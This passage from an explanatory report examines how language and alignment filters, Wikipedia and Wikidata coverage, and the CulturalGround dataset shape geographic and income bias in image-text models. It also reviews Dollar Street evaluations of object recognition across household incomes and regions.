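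The pictures differ between languages, as well as the place names. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 100,000 pictures with English captions and 100,000 with captions in other languages. It identified the correct group for 67% of new pictures shown without captions, compared with 50% by chance. Logos or writing in a few pictures revealed the language, but many pictures appear on the web with captions in several languages, which makes a high score impossible. Discarding a language therefore removes pictures that the remaining ones only partly replace.

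### How the two main filters work

An English-only filter runs a language detector on every caption and removes those not classified as English. DataComp-1B and the English part of LAION-5B were both filtered this way. Such a filter can remove a much larger share of one region's captions than of the dataset as a whole. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 English captions and 100 Spanish captions that name a place. At the shares above, 18 of the English captions and about 26 of the Spanish ones refer to South America. Removing the Spanish captions cuts the total by 9% but the South American captions by about 60%.

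An alignment filter, which scores only how well a caption matches its picture, can also filter by language, though less obviously. The scores usually come from CLIP, and OpenAI gathered CLIP's training data with English search terms, so the model had little chance to learn what Turkish words refer to.

Suppose two websites show the same photograph of an iron stove. One has the alt text "Wood stove in a village house" and the other has "Köy evinde odun sobası", which means the same in Turkish. CLIP represents the English caption close to the photograph, giving the pair a score of, say, 0.27. CLIP's training data rarely pairs the Turkish words with stoves, so the Turkish caption is represented further from the photograph and scores 0.16. These scores are invented, but DataComp's filter does remove pairs that score below about 0.243. It would keep the English pair and remove the Turkish one,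 though the captions are equally accurate. If the photograph were only on the Turkish site, the filtered dataset would not include it.

The same problem can occur with an English caption when the picture shows something rare in CLIP's training data. For example, if the data contained few of the clay ovens that people in eastern Turkey sink into the floor, a clear photograph of one captioned "Oven in a village house" may score below the threshold. Researchers have found lower CLIP scores for pictures from poorer homes, which fits this explanation.

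LAION-5B partly allowed for the language problem by scoring captions in other languages with a multilingual version of CLIP and setting a slightly lower threshold for them, 0.26 instead of 0.28 for English. This helps explain why so many pairs in other languages passed the filter. Many developers train only on the English part of LAION-5B, so they don't benefit from these adjustments.

Alignment scores are unreliable even within English. *Sieve* (Mahmoud, 2024) gives examples from real data. A picture of the Sphinx with the caption "The Great Sphinx of Giza" scored 0.25, while a picture of a living room scored 0.30 with "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand", which hardly describes it. A threshold of 0.28 would keep the living room and drop the Sphinx. *Sieve* instead has another model caption the picture, then compares that caption with the original. This method gives the Sphinx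 0.91 and the living room 0.12. But the captioning model has its own training data, so this approach could bring back the same bias if the model describes unfamiliar objects badly.

### An audit of DataComp's filter

Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured what an alignment filter removes. They scored the smallest version of DataComp's pool, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, with ViT-L/14, the CLIP model that DataComp's organisers had used. They kept the highest-scoring 30% of pairs, as the organisers recommend, and compared how often different kinds of pair passed.

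English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and 48% of them passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, so only about 20% of captions in other languages must have passed. English therefore rose from about a third of the pairs to 57%, even though the filter had no rule about language.

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for when a group is already scarce in the raw data and the filter also removes it at a higher rate. This likely happens to languages with few captions. Telugu makes up 0.036% of Google's crawl, and its share after filtering would be 0.024% if its captions passed at the average rate for non-English languages. The real drop is probably larger, because that average includes French and Spanish, which share an alphabet and many words with English.

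According to Nguyen and colleagues, the audit also found that the filter keeps data related to Western countries more often than data related to other countries. Either the language of the captions or unfamiliar pictures could produce this pattern alone. A multilingual scoring model might fix the first problem but would not necessarily fix the second.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues helps to separate them. They translated all 128 million captions in a larger sample of DataComp's pool into English, scored the pairs again with the same images, and again selected the top 30%. They used a different scoring model, a Data Filtering Network trained on three smaller collections of image-text pairs, including Conceptual Captions 12M. In the table, the size of each language group and the percentage that passed are estimates from their published counts.

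| | Captions originally in English | Captions originally in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the sample | about 40 million | about 88 million |
| Passed with original captions | 20.4 million (51.0%) | 18.0 million (20.5%) |
| Passed with translated captions | 15.4 million (38.5%) | 23.0 million (26.1%) |

With the original captions, the pass rates are close to those in Hong and colleagues' audit, even though the scoring model and language detector were different. Translating the captions cuts the difference between the two groups from 30.5 percentage points to 12.4. Caption language therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the difference, and perhaps more, because clumsy translations lower some scores. The rest could come from those translations, vague original captions, or pictures unlike those in the scoring model's training data. The experiment does not show how much each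 contributes.

Stricter filtering leaves a higher proportion of English captions. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, English captions make up 53% of the top-scoring 30% and 58% of the top-scoring 20%. Gadre and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they sorted 1.28 billion pairs by CLIP score, and they concluded that filtering with CLIP implicitly does some English filtering.

### The case for filtering

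Builders have good reasons to filter. Much alt text does not describe the picture, because a shop has entered a product code or a phone has supplied a file name. Training on such a pair takes as much computing as training on a good one, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

Gadre and colleagues measured the gain from filtering with models that were each trained on 12.8 billion examples, so models with smaller selections processed each pair several times. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.3% with the whole pool, 76.4% with the 3.8 billion pairs that scored highest on alignment, and 79.2% with the 1.4 billion pairs of DataComp-1B. Average accuracy over 38 tests rose from 62.1% with the whole pool to 66.3% with DataComp-1B. The DataComp-1B model also did slightly better on ImageNet than a larger model trained on the English part of LAION-5B, and training it took one-ninth of the computing.

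The improvement comes from which pairs remain, not from the smaller size of the collection. In a version of the experiment at a tenth of the scale, training on the whole pool gave 45.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Training on a random quarter of the pool gave 44.7%, while training on the 30% with the best alignment scores gave 57.8%.

These results strongly support removing noise, but they do not show that the removed Turkish or Telugu pairs were noise. The tests are in English, so a filter that favours English captions raises the share of training data that resembles the test questions. This would improve the scores even if every discarded caption were accurate. In the smaller experiment, filtering only by whether the caption was in English, without checking the picture or how well the caption fit it, raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 50.0%.

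DataComp-1B is fitted to ImageNet even more closely. Its filter kept only English captions with high alignment scores. It also sorted the pictures into 100,000 groups by visual similarity and kept only the groups that were nearest to at least one ImageNet training picture. Since ImageNet's pictures are disproportionately American, a picture of a clay oven that looks like nothing in ImageNet would probably be removed at this step, even with a flawless English caption.

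### Practice since 2025

Some researchers have continued to tune filters to test scores. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes a scoring model that uses the tests' own training examples to learn how much weight to give each image-text pair. In DataComp's 128-million-pair competition, training on the filtered data gave 40.1% accuracy on ImageNet, two percentage points higher than any earlier entry. Training on the unfiltered pool gives 17.6%. With this method, which pairs count as good depends largely on which tests are chosen. It could in principle favour Telugu captions or Kenyan kitchens if the tests included them, but this would do little to raise scores on the usual tests.

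Wang and colleagues left out both the language filter and the quality filter for their main collection. For comparison, they made a set of 5 billion English pairs filtered with CLIP, and another set of the same size filtered with a model they had trained on the raw multilingual data. Models trained on either filtered set did worse on tests of cultural diversity than models trained on the main collection, so replacing CLIP with a multilingual scoring model did not remove the problem. They also raised each of the seven low-resource languages to 1% of the training data, a thousandfold increase for Maori.

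Google compromised with SigLIP 2, released in February 2025, by taking 90% of the training pairs from English pages and 10% from pages in other languages. English still has a far larger share than in the raw crawl, where it makes up about a third. Meta selected the training pairs for Meta CLIP 2, from the same year, by matching captions against word lists in some 300 languages instead of using a scoring model. It then balanced the results within each language, so Turkish captions do not compete with English ones for inclusion.

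The older English collections are still in use. In 2026, Basu and colleagues described the English part of Re-LAION, DataComp-1B and Conceptual Captions 12M as common training data for image-text models. A developer who uses one of these sets today inherits the choice of languages its makers made several years ago.

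## What Wikipedia and its sister projects cover

Developers who want pictures of a particular country's culture often use Wikipedia and two of its sister projects, Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, which are much smaller sources than the web crawls. Wikidata is a database of facts with an entry, or item, for each person, place or thing. Wikimedia Commons stores freely licensed pictures. The Wikipedia-based WIT collection has only about one image for every 500 pairs in LAION-5B, but Wikipedia's English edition also supplied much of the word list that OpenAI used to gather CLIP's training data. According to Legit.ng's *Wikipedia Turns 25, Showcasing Africa's Growing Influence in the Global Knowledge Economy*, Google, Amazon and Microsoft reuse Wikipedia's content through a paid service.

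Wikidata also provides ready-made lists of a country's temples, dishes or singers, which alt text cannot. Researchers take names from these lists, find pictures on Commons and turn the recorded facts into questions for training and testing models. A dish missing from Wikidata may therefore be missing from both the training data and the tests.

### Articles by country and language

The best-known counts of Wikipedia's geography are old. The New Statesman (2014) reported that 84% of the articles tagged with a map location, across 44 language editions, were about places in Europe and North America. Antarctica had 14,959 such articles, more than any country in Africa. Japan had just over 94,000, more than the Middle East and North Africa combined. These counts include monuments, towns and battlefields but leave out subjects without coordinates, such as recipes and dances.

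Wikipedia now has more than 65 million articles in some 300 languages, but an edition's size is a poor guide to what it covers. Automated programs have inflated the Swedish edition and the one in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, according to Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia*. In 2015 the Cebuano edition had 1.2 million articles, but only about 0.1% of them were about the places, people or traditions of Cebuano speakers.

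Across 40 Wikipedia editions that year, local articles made up about a quarter of each edition on average. An article counted as local if its coordinates fell where people speak the edition's language, if its title named the language or territory, or if it belonged to a related category and at least 15% of its links led to other local articles. The local share was 49% in Japanese, 47% in English and 18% in Swahili. Multiplying these shares by the size of each edition gives about 480,000 local articles in Japanese and 5,300 in Swahili.

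On average, about half of an edition's local articles existed in no other language. The English edition had counterparts for only a third of the local articles in other editions, so a developer who uses English Wikipedia alone misses most of what other communities have written about themselves.

As with web captions, the mix of countries depends on the language. Nayeem and Rafiei took a sample in French, German, Spanish and Japanese from WIT, a dataset based on Wikipedia. The American share was 8.5%, compared with 20.0% in a set of English captions, but the world's ten largest economies still made up 53.5% of the sample. The sample contained no Hindi or Swahili, so it doesn't show how far those languages would shift the balance.

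### People in Wikidata

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) analysed the 6.5 million people in Wikidata in August 2026. Western Europe and North America had about 53% of the citizenship statements, 3.8 times their 14% share of the world's population. (Kronk reports a ratio of 5.5, which does not follow from those two figures.) Norway, with fewer than 6 million inhabitants, had 3.4% of the statements, and Indonesia, with some 280 million, had 4.1%. Only 38% of the people had any citizenship recorded, and the rest may have a different mix of nationalities.

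Coverage is also uneven within countries. Of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 2.5% were rural, against a worldwide baseline of 27.4%. The true gap is probably smaller, because Kronk could not classify the birthplaces of another 508,000 people, often for lack of coordinates, which are missing more often for villages than for cities.

Each Wikidata item can have a name, or label, in any number of languages. Every person in Kronk's data had an English label, while 68% had a German one, 18% a Hindi one and 5% a Swahili one. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites a finding that 11 languages account for half of all Wikidata content. A program that writes questions from Wikidata cannot write one in Hindi about a person who has only an English label.

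### Why some places have more

Internet access is part of the explanation. *Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism*, an analysis of where Wikipedia's editors are, found that people take part more in countries with more broadband. The relationship is nonlinear, and the benefit keeps growing once a country has more than about 450,000 connections. A country's population, its broadband and the number of edits made there account for much of the variation in how many articles cover its places. The number of edits explains less than it seems to, because people tend to write about their surroundings, so a count of a country's edits is partly a count of the articles about it.

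Internet access alone does not ensure coverage. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are rich and well connected, but in the 2014 research they had far fewer articles than expected from these three factors.

People in North America and Europe wrote most of the Wikipedia content about their own regions, while local people wrote only a small minority of the content about Latin America and the Middle East, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Explaining locally-contributed content in Wikipedia about Sub-Saharan Africa*. Recruiting more editors in poorer countries may do less to balance coverage than one would expect. Mark Graham, who led the research on editors, said in the University of Oxford's *Study maps how the world view is 'shaped by Wikipedia editors'* that people in those countries are also drawn to write about places that already have plenty of coverage.

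Wikipedia's editors keep an article only if its subject is "notable", which in practice usually means that independent published sources have discussed it. A dish that millions of people cook but no book or newspaper has described may not qualify. Editors may also apply the rule unevenly. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, cites evidence that women and people of colour are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. That evidence is about gender and race, so it supports a similar claim about countries only by analogy.

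### From Wikidata items to training questions

In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) used Wikidata and Commons to build CulturalGround, a training set of pictures with questions and answers in 39 languages. They began with 42 countries, excluding the United States, and 76 properties they considered culturally relevant, such as country of origin, religion and heritage status. Wikidata stores each fact as a triple of item, property and value. The team selected an item if a triple linked it to one of these countries through one of these properties. For example, the clock tower of Plovdiv qualifies because its country is Bulgaria. An item also needed a label or description in at least one of the 39 languages.

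The team then took the main image from the Wikidata item and, where possible, others from the matching category on Commons, for a total of one to three per item. About 1.9 million items had a picture.

A program then filled in templates. For place of birth, the English question is "Where was this person born?" and the answer template is "{name} was born in {place}". Each item also got a question asking what the picture shows. The program wrote questions in every language the item had a label in, so an item with five usable facts and labels in four languages would produce (5 + 1) × 4 = 24 questions, and the same item with a label in only one language would produce 6. To keep famous items from dominating, the team limited the number of facts per item to the median for its country.

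Template questions sound stilted, so language models (mainly Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B) rewrote them, with instructions to sound natural, add a little context and avoid revealing what was in the picture. This did not always work. One published example, in Indonesian, asks which country Nina Nesbitt comes from, although the model was supposed to leave her name out. Another asks which language "the French actress" in the photograph speaks. A model can answer either question without the picture.

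Finally, models that process images checked whether each picture matched its question and answer. This reduced 22.0 million open-ended question-answer pairs to 14.2 million, so the 22 million in the paper's abstract is the count before filtering. The team also generated 8.2 million multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and kept 6.6 million.

### Which countries CulturalGround covers

Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Spain have 55% of the items. The six African countries (Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya, Ethiopia, Tanzania and Rwanda) together have 0.5%, fewer than Greece. The table's figures per million inhabitants use rounded population estimates.

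| Country | Items with pictures | Items per million people | Pictures | Question pairs kept | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 332,650 | 4,000 | 350,828 | 1,506,438 | 53% |
| France | 268,298 | 3,900 | 276,983 | 1,435,627 | 53% |
| Czechia | 110,384 | 10,000 | 198,223 | 679,115 | 68% |
| Japan | 82,690 | 670 | 145,843 | 799,963 | 66% |
| China | 38,435 | 27 | 68,858 | 365,277 | 78% |
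| India | 29,574 | 20 | 72,683 | 542,516 | 76% |
| Indonesia | 9,026 | 32 | 22,060 | 148,594 | 58% |
| Nigeria | 2,519 | 11 | 6,368 | 53,213 | 69% |
| Kenya | 1,120 | 20 | 2,763 | 29,164 | 80% |
| Ethiopia | 880 | 7 | 2,163 | 23,713 | 79% |

Nyandwi and colleagues observe that countries with a higher GDP tend to have more items and pictures. Coverage also rises with GDP in web captions, but the link looks looser in Wikidata. China's economy is several times the size of Germany's, but it has about a ninth as many items, and Czechia has more items than Japan. Kronk also found that Czech was unusually common, recorded as a language of 7.4% of the people who had a language listed. An active group of volunteers, or a library or heritage office that shares its whole catalogue, can probably add more to Wikidata than a large economy does. If so, a small country could improve its coverage fairly cheaply.

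A large number of questions in a language does not mean that the data covers its speakers' culture. Before filtering, Irish had 965,000 open-ended questions and Hindi had 78,000, although Hindi has hundreds of times as many speakers. This is probably because people or programs have copied many names into Irish on Wikidata. Most of the Irish-language questions cannot be about Ireland, which has only 185,000 questions in all languages combined.

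Unlike the alignment filters used on web captions, the filter kept a larger share of the Kenyan and Ethiopian questions than of the German and French ones. This is not clear evidence of better quality, because the checking model was instructed to accept a pair whenever it was unsure. The instructions included a note that this might happen often with obscure items. A model with little information about Ethiopia would detect fewer mistakes in Ethiopian questions.

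The team tried to even out the countries in its training data with temperature sampling, which draws from a country with n examples in proportion to n^(1/T). With the team's value of T = 4, Germany's 52-fold lead over Kenya in question pairs would shrink to about 2.7-fold. But the model trained on 13 million open-ended questions, and a selection that large can be this even only if it repeats questions from countries with few examples many times. If the team drew the questions from the 14.2 million filtered pairs without repeats, it left out only 1.2 million. Even if all of those had been German, Germany would still have had ten times as many questions as Kenya.

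### What training on it changed

Nyandwi and colleagues made CulturalPangea by further training Pangea-7B, a multilingual model that answers questions about pictures. They used the 13 million open-ended questions, 5 million multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, 5.8 million general examples to preserve the model's existing skills, and 90,000 questions about BBC news stories. The table shows both models' scores in languages other than English.

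| Test | Task | Pangea | CulturalPangea | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | Local people's questions about pictures from their country | 56.9 | 59.1 | +2.2 |
| MaRVL | Judging statements about pairs of pictures | 78.7 | 80.3 | +1.6 |
| ALM-Bench | Questions on 19 cultural domains | 59.9 | 63.5 | +3.6 |
| MERLIN | Naming people and things in the news | 66.0 | 81.1 | +15.1 |
| M3Exam | School exam questions | 42.0 | 46.7 | +4.7 |
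| MaXM | General questions about pictures | 53.3 | 53.9 | +0.6 |
| XM100 | Writing captions | 29.7 | 36.9 | +7.2 |
| Average | | 55.3 | 60.3 | +5.0 |

CulturalPangea's average gain of 5.0 points overstates what it learned about culture. Its mean gain on the three tests of cultural understanding (CVQA, MaRVL and ALM-Bench) was 2.5 points. Llama 3.2, a somewhat larger general model with 11 billion parameters, scored 69.6 on CVQA without this training, though it did worse than CulturalPangea on the other six tests.

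The largest gain, on MERLIN, came partly from training on questions with the same answer format. An answer on MERLIN is correct only if it exactly matches the title of a Wikipedia page. The 90,000 BBC questions also required these titles, in English and the same five languages as MERLIN. When the team also accepted alternative names and longer answers containing the title, the gain fell from about 15 points to 7.6.

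The captioning gain has another explanation. Pangea scored zero in Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, while CulturalPangea scored between 27.6 and 84.1. These four languages account for more than three-quarters of the average gain across 35 languages. A score of zero suggests that Pangea was failing at the task altogether, perhaps by writing in the wrong language, and many kinds of further training might have fixed that.

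Accuracy also improved in some languages, including some with little data. In Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, it rose from 21.0% to 36.2% on ALM-Bench, with only about 12,400 open-ended Sinhala questions in the filtered set. But the Sinhala score on CVQA stayed at 39.1%. CVQA has only a few hundred questions per language, so small changes in its scores are unreliable, but a 15-point gain would have been visible.

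One limitation is that the team kept the image encoder, a version of CLIP, fixed during training and updated only the language model and the part that connects it to the encoder. If the encoder gives a charcoal stove and a bucket nearly the same representation, the rest of the model has little information to tell them apart, however many facts about stoves it learns.

The other limit is the kind of knowledge Wikidata holds. A model trained on such facts might name the dress and its country of origin from a wedding photograph. It would be less likely to learn who pays for the meal, when guests hand over money or which jokes would cause offence. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their data poorly represents social norms, dialects and unspoken values.

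### Landmarks, food and clothing

Wikidata also covers some cultural domains much better than others. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) collected items from 29 countries in seven domains: landmarks, historical events, sportspeople, sports teams, cuisine, clothing and festivals. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of the items, while there were few records of cuisine and clothing.

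Some of that difference is because the team searched for nearly 40 types of landmark, from lighthouses to nightclubs, but only four types of food and five of clothing. Some of it comes from the subjects themselves. Every old church is a separate item, often with an official heritage number, while a stew that a whole region cooks is one item at most.

The same paper includes a table of countries by domain, which shows how two models answered vague requests, such as a request for dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef. Each figure is the fraction of answers that mentioned something from a given country, so the table does not measure these gaps in coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned American dishes in about half of its answers (0.52) and Ethiopian dishes in none. It also mentioned no Indian sportspeople, although Wikidata includes Indian cricketers. GPT-4o's score for clothing is the same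 as its score for historical events in each of the 29 countries, which is almost certainly a copying error.

CulturalGround's most common categories also depend on what people have catalogued. They include temples and villages for India, church buildings for Portugal, metro and railway stations for China, and photographs and negatives for Brazil. Stations are probably common in the Chinese data because they are easy to list completely, rather than because they are central to Chinese culture.

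Training also helped some domains more than others. On ALM-Bench, CulturalPangea's accuracy on heritage rose from 64.4% to 71.8%, a relative improvement of 11.5%. The relative improvement was 9.2% for food, 2.1% for religion and 0.7% for festivals. Food benefited despite having relatively few items. Festivals may be harder because a photograph of a street crowd often does not show which festival it is.

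To fill the gaps, Stepanyan and colleagues asked people in nine of the 29 countries, including Ghana, India and Mexico, to contribute examples of food, clothing and festivals. This produced about 200 items per domain that neither Wikidata nor a language model had supplied. The researchers left out the other 20 countries because the process was slow and expensive.

### Tests that share a source with the training data

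Many tests of cultural knowledge take their subjects from the same databases. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators in the Global South, notes that earlier tests often queried online knowledge bases for food, art or fashion, and that culture as people live it is much richer. If a model's training data also comes from those databases, its score can rise without any improvement on what the databases omit.

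Suppose a country has 1,000 dishes that its people would recognise, and Wikidata lists 100 of them. A developer trains a model on pictures of those 100, and the model recognises 90% of them in new photographs but only 20% of the other 900. It would score 90% on a test drawn from Wikidata but 27% on a test of all 1,000 dishes, since it would recognise 90 + 180 of them. Removing duplicate pictures from the training data would not correct this, because the other 900 dishes would still be missing from the list.

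MERLIN illustrates the risk because its answers are Wikipedia titles linked to Wikidata items, and CulturalGround trains a model to name Wikidata items. The BBC questions were close enough to MERLIN that the team had to remove 4,575 overlapping examples. CVQA's questions come from people in the countries concerned, and the gain on CVQA was a seventh as large as on MERLIN. Practice with titles accounts for some of that difference, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the shared source.

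*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CulturalBind, a test that takes many of its subjects from CulturalGround and its questions from Wikipedia. It covers 1,090 general concepts, such as types of instrument or dish, instead of individual buildings and people. Leaving out named places largely removes the dominance of landmarks, and food and drink make up nearly 40% of the concepts. Africa is still underrepresented, with only 65 of the concepts, which Nikandrou and colleagues attribute to gaps in Wikidata and Wikipedia.

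Because the models they tested had probably trained on Wikipedia's text, they also checked how much this helped. Training on text about an instrument evidently does not teach a model what the instrument looks like. They asked the same kinds of factual question once with the concept's name and once with a picture and a general phrase such as "this wind instrument". The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52.2 with the name and 33.7 with the picture. Larger models did not close the gap. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models, the score for describing a concept from its name rose by 21 points, while the score for recognising it in a picture rose by less than 2.

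## Recognising household objects across incomes and regions

If gaps in the training data reduce accuracy, a model should make more mistakes on pictures from homes and countries that are rare in the data. Household objects make a good test because every family has to cook, wash and sleep, whatever objects it uses. Most of the evidence comes from Dollar Street because its photographs are labelled with each family's income and country.

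### The first test

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six systems on 20,455 Dollar Street photographs of 117 kinds of object. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was an academic model trained on public images. Each system produced its five top predictions for each photograph, and people in the United States judged whether any of them matched the label.

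All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer households. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was also about 15 points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems misidentified soap as food in a photograph from a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month.

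DeVries and colleagues suggested two causes. Public image collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and researchers usually build them by searching for English words. A search for "wedding" on the photo site Flickr brings up quite different pictures in Hindi and in English. The team could not test either cause directly because they had only finished systems to examine.

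### CLIP and household income

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, repeated the test with CLIP. They turned each photograph's label into a caption, such as "This is a photo of a toilet", and used CLIP to score how well the caption matched the photograph. The scores had a moderate rank correlation with household income (0.35). The table shows average scores for three sizes of CLIP, the largest of which was trained on LAION data.

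| Income quartile | Monthly income | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Lower-middle | $195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| Upper-middle | $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| Rich | $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

Scores stop rising at the upper-middle income quartile, so the main difference is between the poorest homes and the rest. The gap between the poor and rich quartiles is 0.023 in the smallest model and 0.042 in the largest. The models' scores are not on the same scale, so this does not prove that the gap grows with model size, but there is no sign that it shrinks.

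Even a difference of 0.02 can affect which photographs appear in search results. For a label with 100 photographs, Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring photographs from the whole collection and counted how many had that label. A group's recall is the fraction of its photographs found this way. CLIP's recall was only 13.5% for the poor quartile. For "toilet paper", recall was 86.5% in the rich quartile and 7.3% in the poor one. Seven of the ten countries with the lowest recall were in Africa.

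Some of CLIP's successes in poor homes are also doubtful. Photographs labelled "get water" scored well if they showed a lake or a puddle, probably because CLIP responds to single words in a caption more than to the whole phrase.

### Progress on ImageNet and on global pictures

Average accuracy has risen a great deal since 2019. In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether this progress had closed the gap, using 98 models that ranged from small, older networks to CLIP models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. For each test, they fitted a straight line relating a model's accuracy to its accuracy on ImageNet. Each extra point on ImageNet went with an average of 1.44 extra points on three harder ImageNet-style tests, which include drawings and objects seen from odd angles,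 but only 0.53 points on Dollar Street. Overall, they estimated that progress on the standard tests was about 2.5 times the progress on global pictures.

Better models did not narrow the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street, which widened from 5.4 points among the weakest models to 19.1 among the best. Very weak models almost inevitably have small gaps, because a model that recognises 10% of the European photographs cannot have a gap of more than 10 points. Among more capable models the change was modest, with an average gap of 14.5 points for the widely used ResNet models and a gap of 17.0 for the best CLIP model.

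On GeoDE, the gap was much smaller and did not widen. It averaged 5.0 points for the ResNets and was 6.5 for the best CLIP model. GeoDE's photographers were internet users in 19 countries, so they probably included few people from very poor families like those in Dollar Street. GeoDE's labels are also easier to match. For most of the models, Richards and colleagues had to map each label to ImageNet's categories, and a GeoDE label could match as many as 25 of them, while a Dollar Street label matched only one.

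Gaps were no smaller for larger models or for models trained on more data, though the estimates were too uncertain to show whether greater model or data size widened them. Standard techniques for training more robust models had mixed results. The best, AugMix, which trains on distorted copies of each picture, reduced the gap by 0.9 points on Dollar Street and 1.9 on GeoDE.

### Results for newer models

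Developers still report Dollar Street results, mostly using a procedure from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). The procedure sorts 289 households into three income groups using a logarithmic formula, with boundaries at about $90 and $1,800 a month. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) used this procedure to show that a model trained on unlabelled web images improved most for low-income homes and for Africa.

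The same procedure gives a rough comparison of two generations of Meta's DINO models, which learn from pictures without captions. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a 31.7% difference between high- and low-income households, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports a 23% difference. The gap between Europe and Africa also narrowed, but it is hard to tell by how much because the papers give different figures for the older model. *DINOv3* reports a gap of just over 14% for the new model and just over 17% for DINOv2, while *DINOv2* reported 25.7%.

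The figures show that a large gap remained in a leading image model of 2025. They are for image encoders, so they do not measure the accuracy of the assistants that most people now use to ask about a photograph.

### Separating income from region

In the Dollar Street dataset, the African photographs come from much poorer homes than the European ones. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) analysed a version in which low-income homes supply 55% of the African photographs and none of the European ones. Comparing the two continents therefore partly means comparing richer homes with poorer ones.

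To hold the country constant, DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis with 2,221 photographs from India alone, and accuracy still tended to rise with income. Richards and colleagues held income roughly constant by comparing African and European photographs from the same income quartile. In the two quartiles they reported, one of the smaller CLIP models was 6.6 and 8.7 points less accurate on the African photographs. These gaps are about half the best CLIP model's 17-point gap across all incomes. Because the figures are for different models, the comparison is only weak evidence that income and region each contribute substantially to the gap.

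### How the pictures differ

An object photographed in a poor home may be harder to recognise because it looks different, is partly hidden, or is in a dark room. Gustafson and colleagues asked ten annotators in South-East Asia to record such differences for about 14,000 photographs. The annotators compared each photograph with three typical ones of the same kind of object and chose from 16 factors, such as colour, pose, texture and lighting, to describe how it differed.

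Most factors were about equally common at all incomes. Texture was the exception, since the annotators marked it in 10.2% of low-income photographs and 2.0% of high-income ones. To see which factors went with mistakes, the team calculated an error ratio:

error ratio = (share of errors with the factor − share of all photographs with it) ÷ share of all photographs with it

The error ratio measures how much more common a factor marked by annotators is among misclassified photographs than among all photographs. A ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. CLIP's accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes, and its error ratios were 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for partly hidden objects, and 0.73 for objects that looked small. Among low-income homes alone, texture had the highest ratio, at 1.7, and hidden objects and dark lighting were also strongly linked to errors. Other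 kinds of model had similar weaknesses.

Texture cannot explain most of the low-income errors, though. If it is 2.7 times as common among those errors as among low-income photographs overall, it appears in only about 28% of them. The factors also depend on which photographs were chosen as typical, and these were the ones that an existing model classified correctly with the most confidence. If they came mostly from richer homes, "different texture" may often just mean that a floor was earth instead of tile.

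Gustafson and colleagues also compared an ordinary model with one trained to rely less on texture. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3% on low-income photographs with unusual texture, but only from 32.2% to 33.0% across all photographs.

Gustafson and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.05), so low resolution is not the problem, although dark rooms may be. The number of training pictures for each kind of object had only a weak correlation with accuracy (below 0.25), and they concluded that imbalance between classes explains very little. That is reasonable for the total number of pictures of each object, but the test does not cover where those pictures were taken. A training set could contain thousands of sofas and hardly any from African homes.

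### Labels that do not name the object

Many of the labels in Dollar Street describe what a family uses an object for. A photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show clay pots that keep food cool, and one labelled "toilet paper" may show leaves, grass, newspaper or water. If a model correctly predicts "leaves" for a photograph labelled "toilet paper", the prediction is counted as an error. Low recall for toilet paper in poor homes therefore partly reflects how few of those homes use toilet paper.

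Translating the labels for older models made the accuracy gaps worse. Of the 98 models that Richards and colleagues tested, 80 could answer only with ImageNet's categories, so the team translated "washing clothes" as "washing machine", "doing dishes" as "dishwasher" and "roof" as "tile roof". A photograph of someone washing clothes in a river counted as correctly labelled only if the model called it a washing machine. The other 18 models, mostly CLIP models, used the original labels and still had large gaps, so translation cannot fully explain them.

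Poor labels could make a gap in scores widen as models improve. Suppose the labels name the visible object in 90% of European photographs and 70% of African ones, and a model recognises objects equally well in both. If it recognises 20% of objects, it scores 18% in Europe and 14% in Africa, a gap of 4 points. If a better model recognises 80%, it scores 72% and 56%, a gap of 16 points. These numbers are invented, but the result looks a lot like the widening on Dollar Street.

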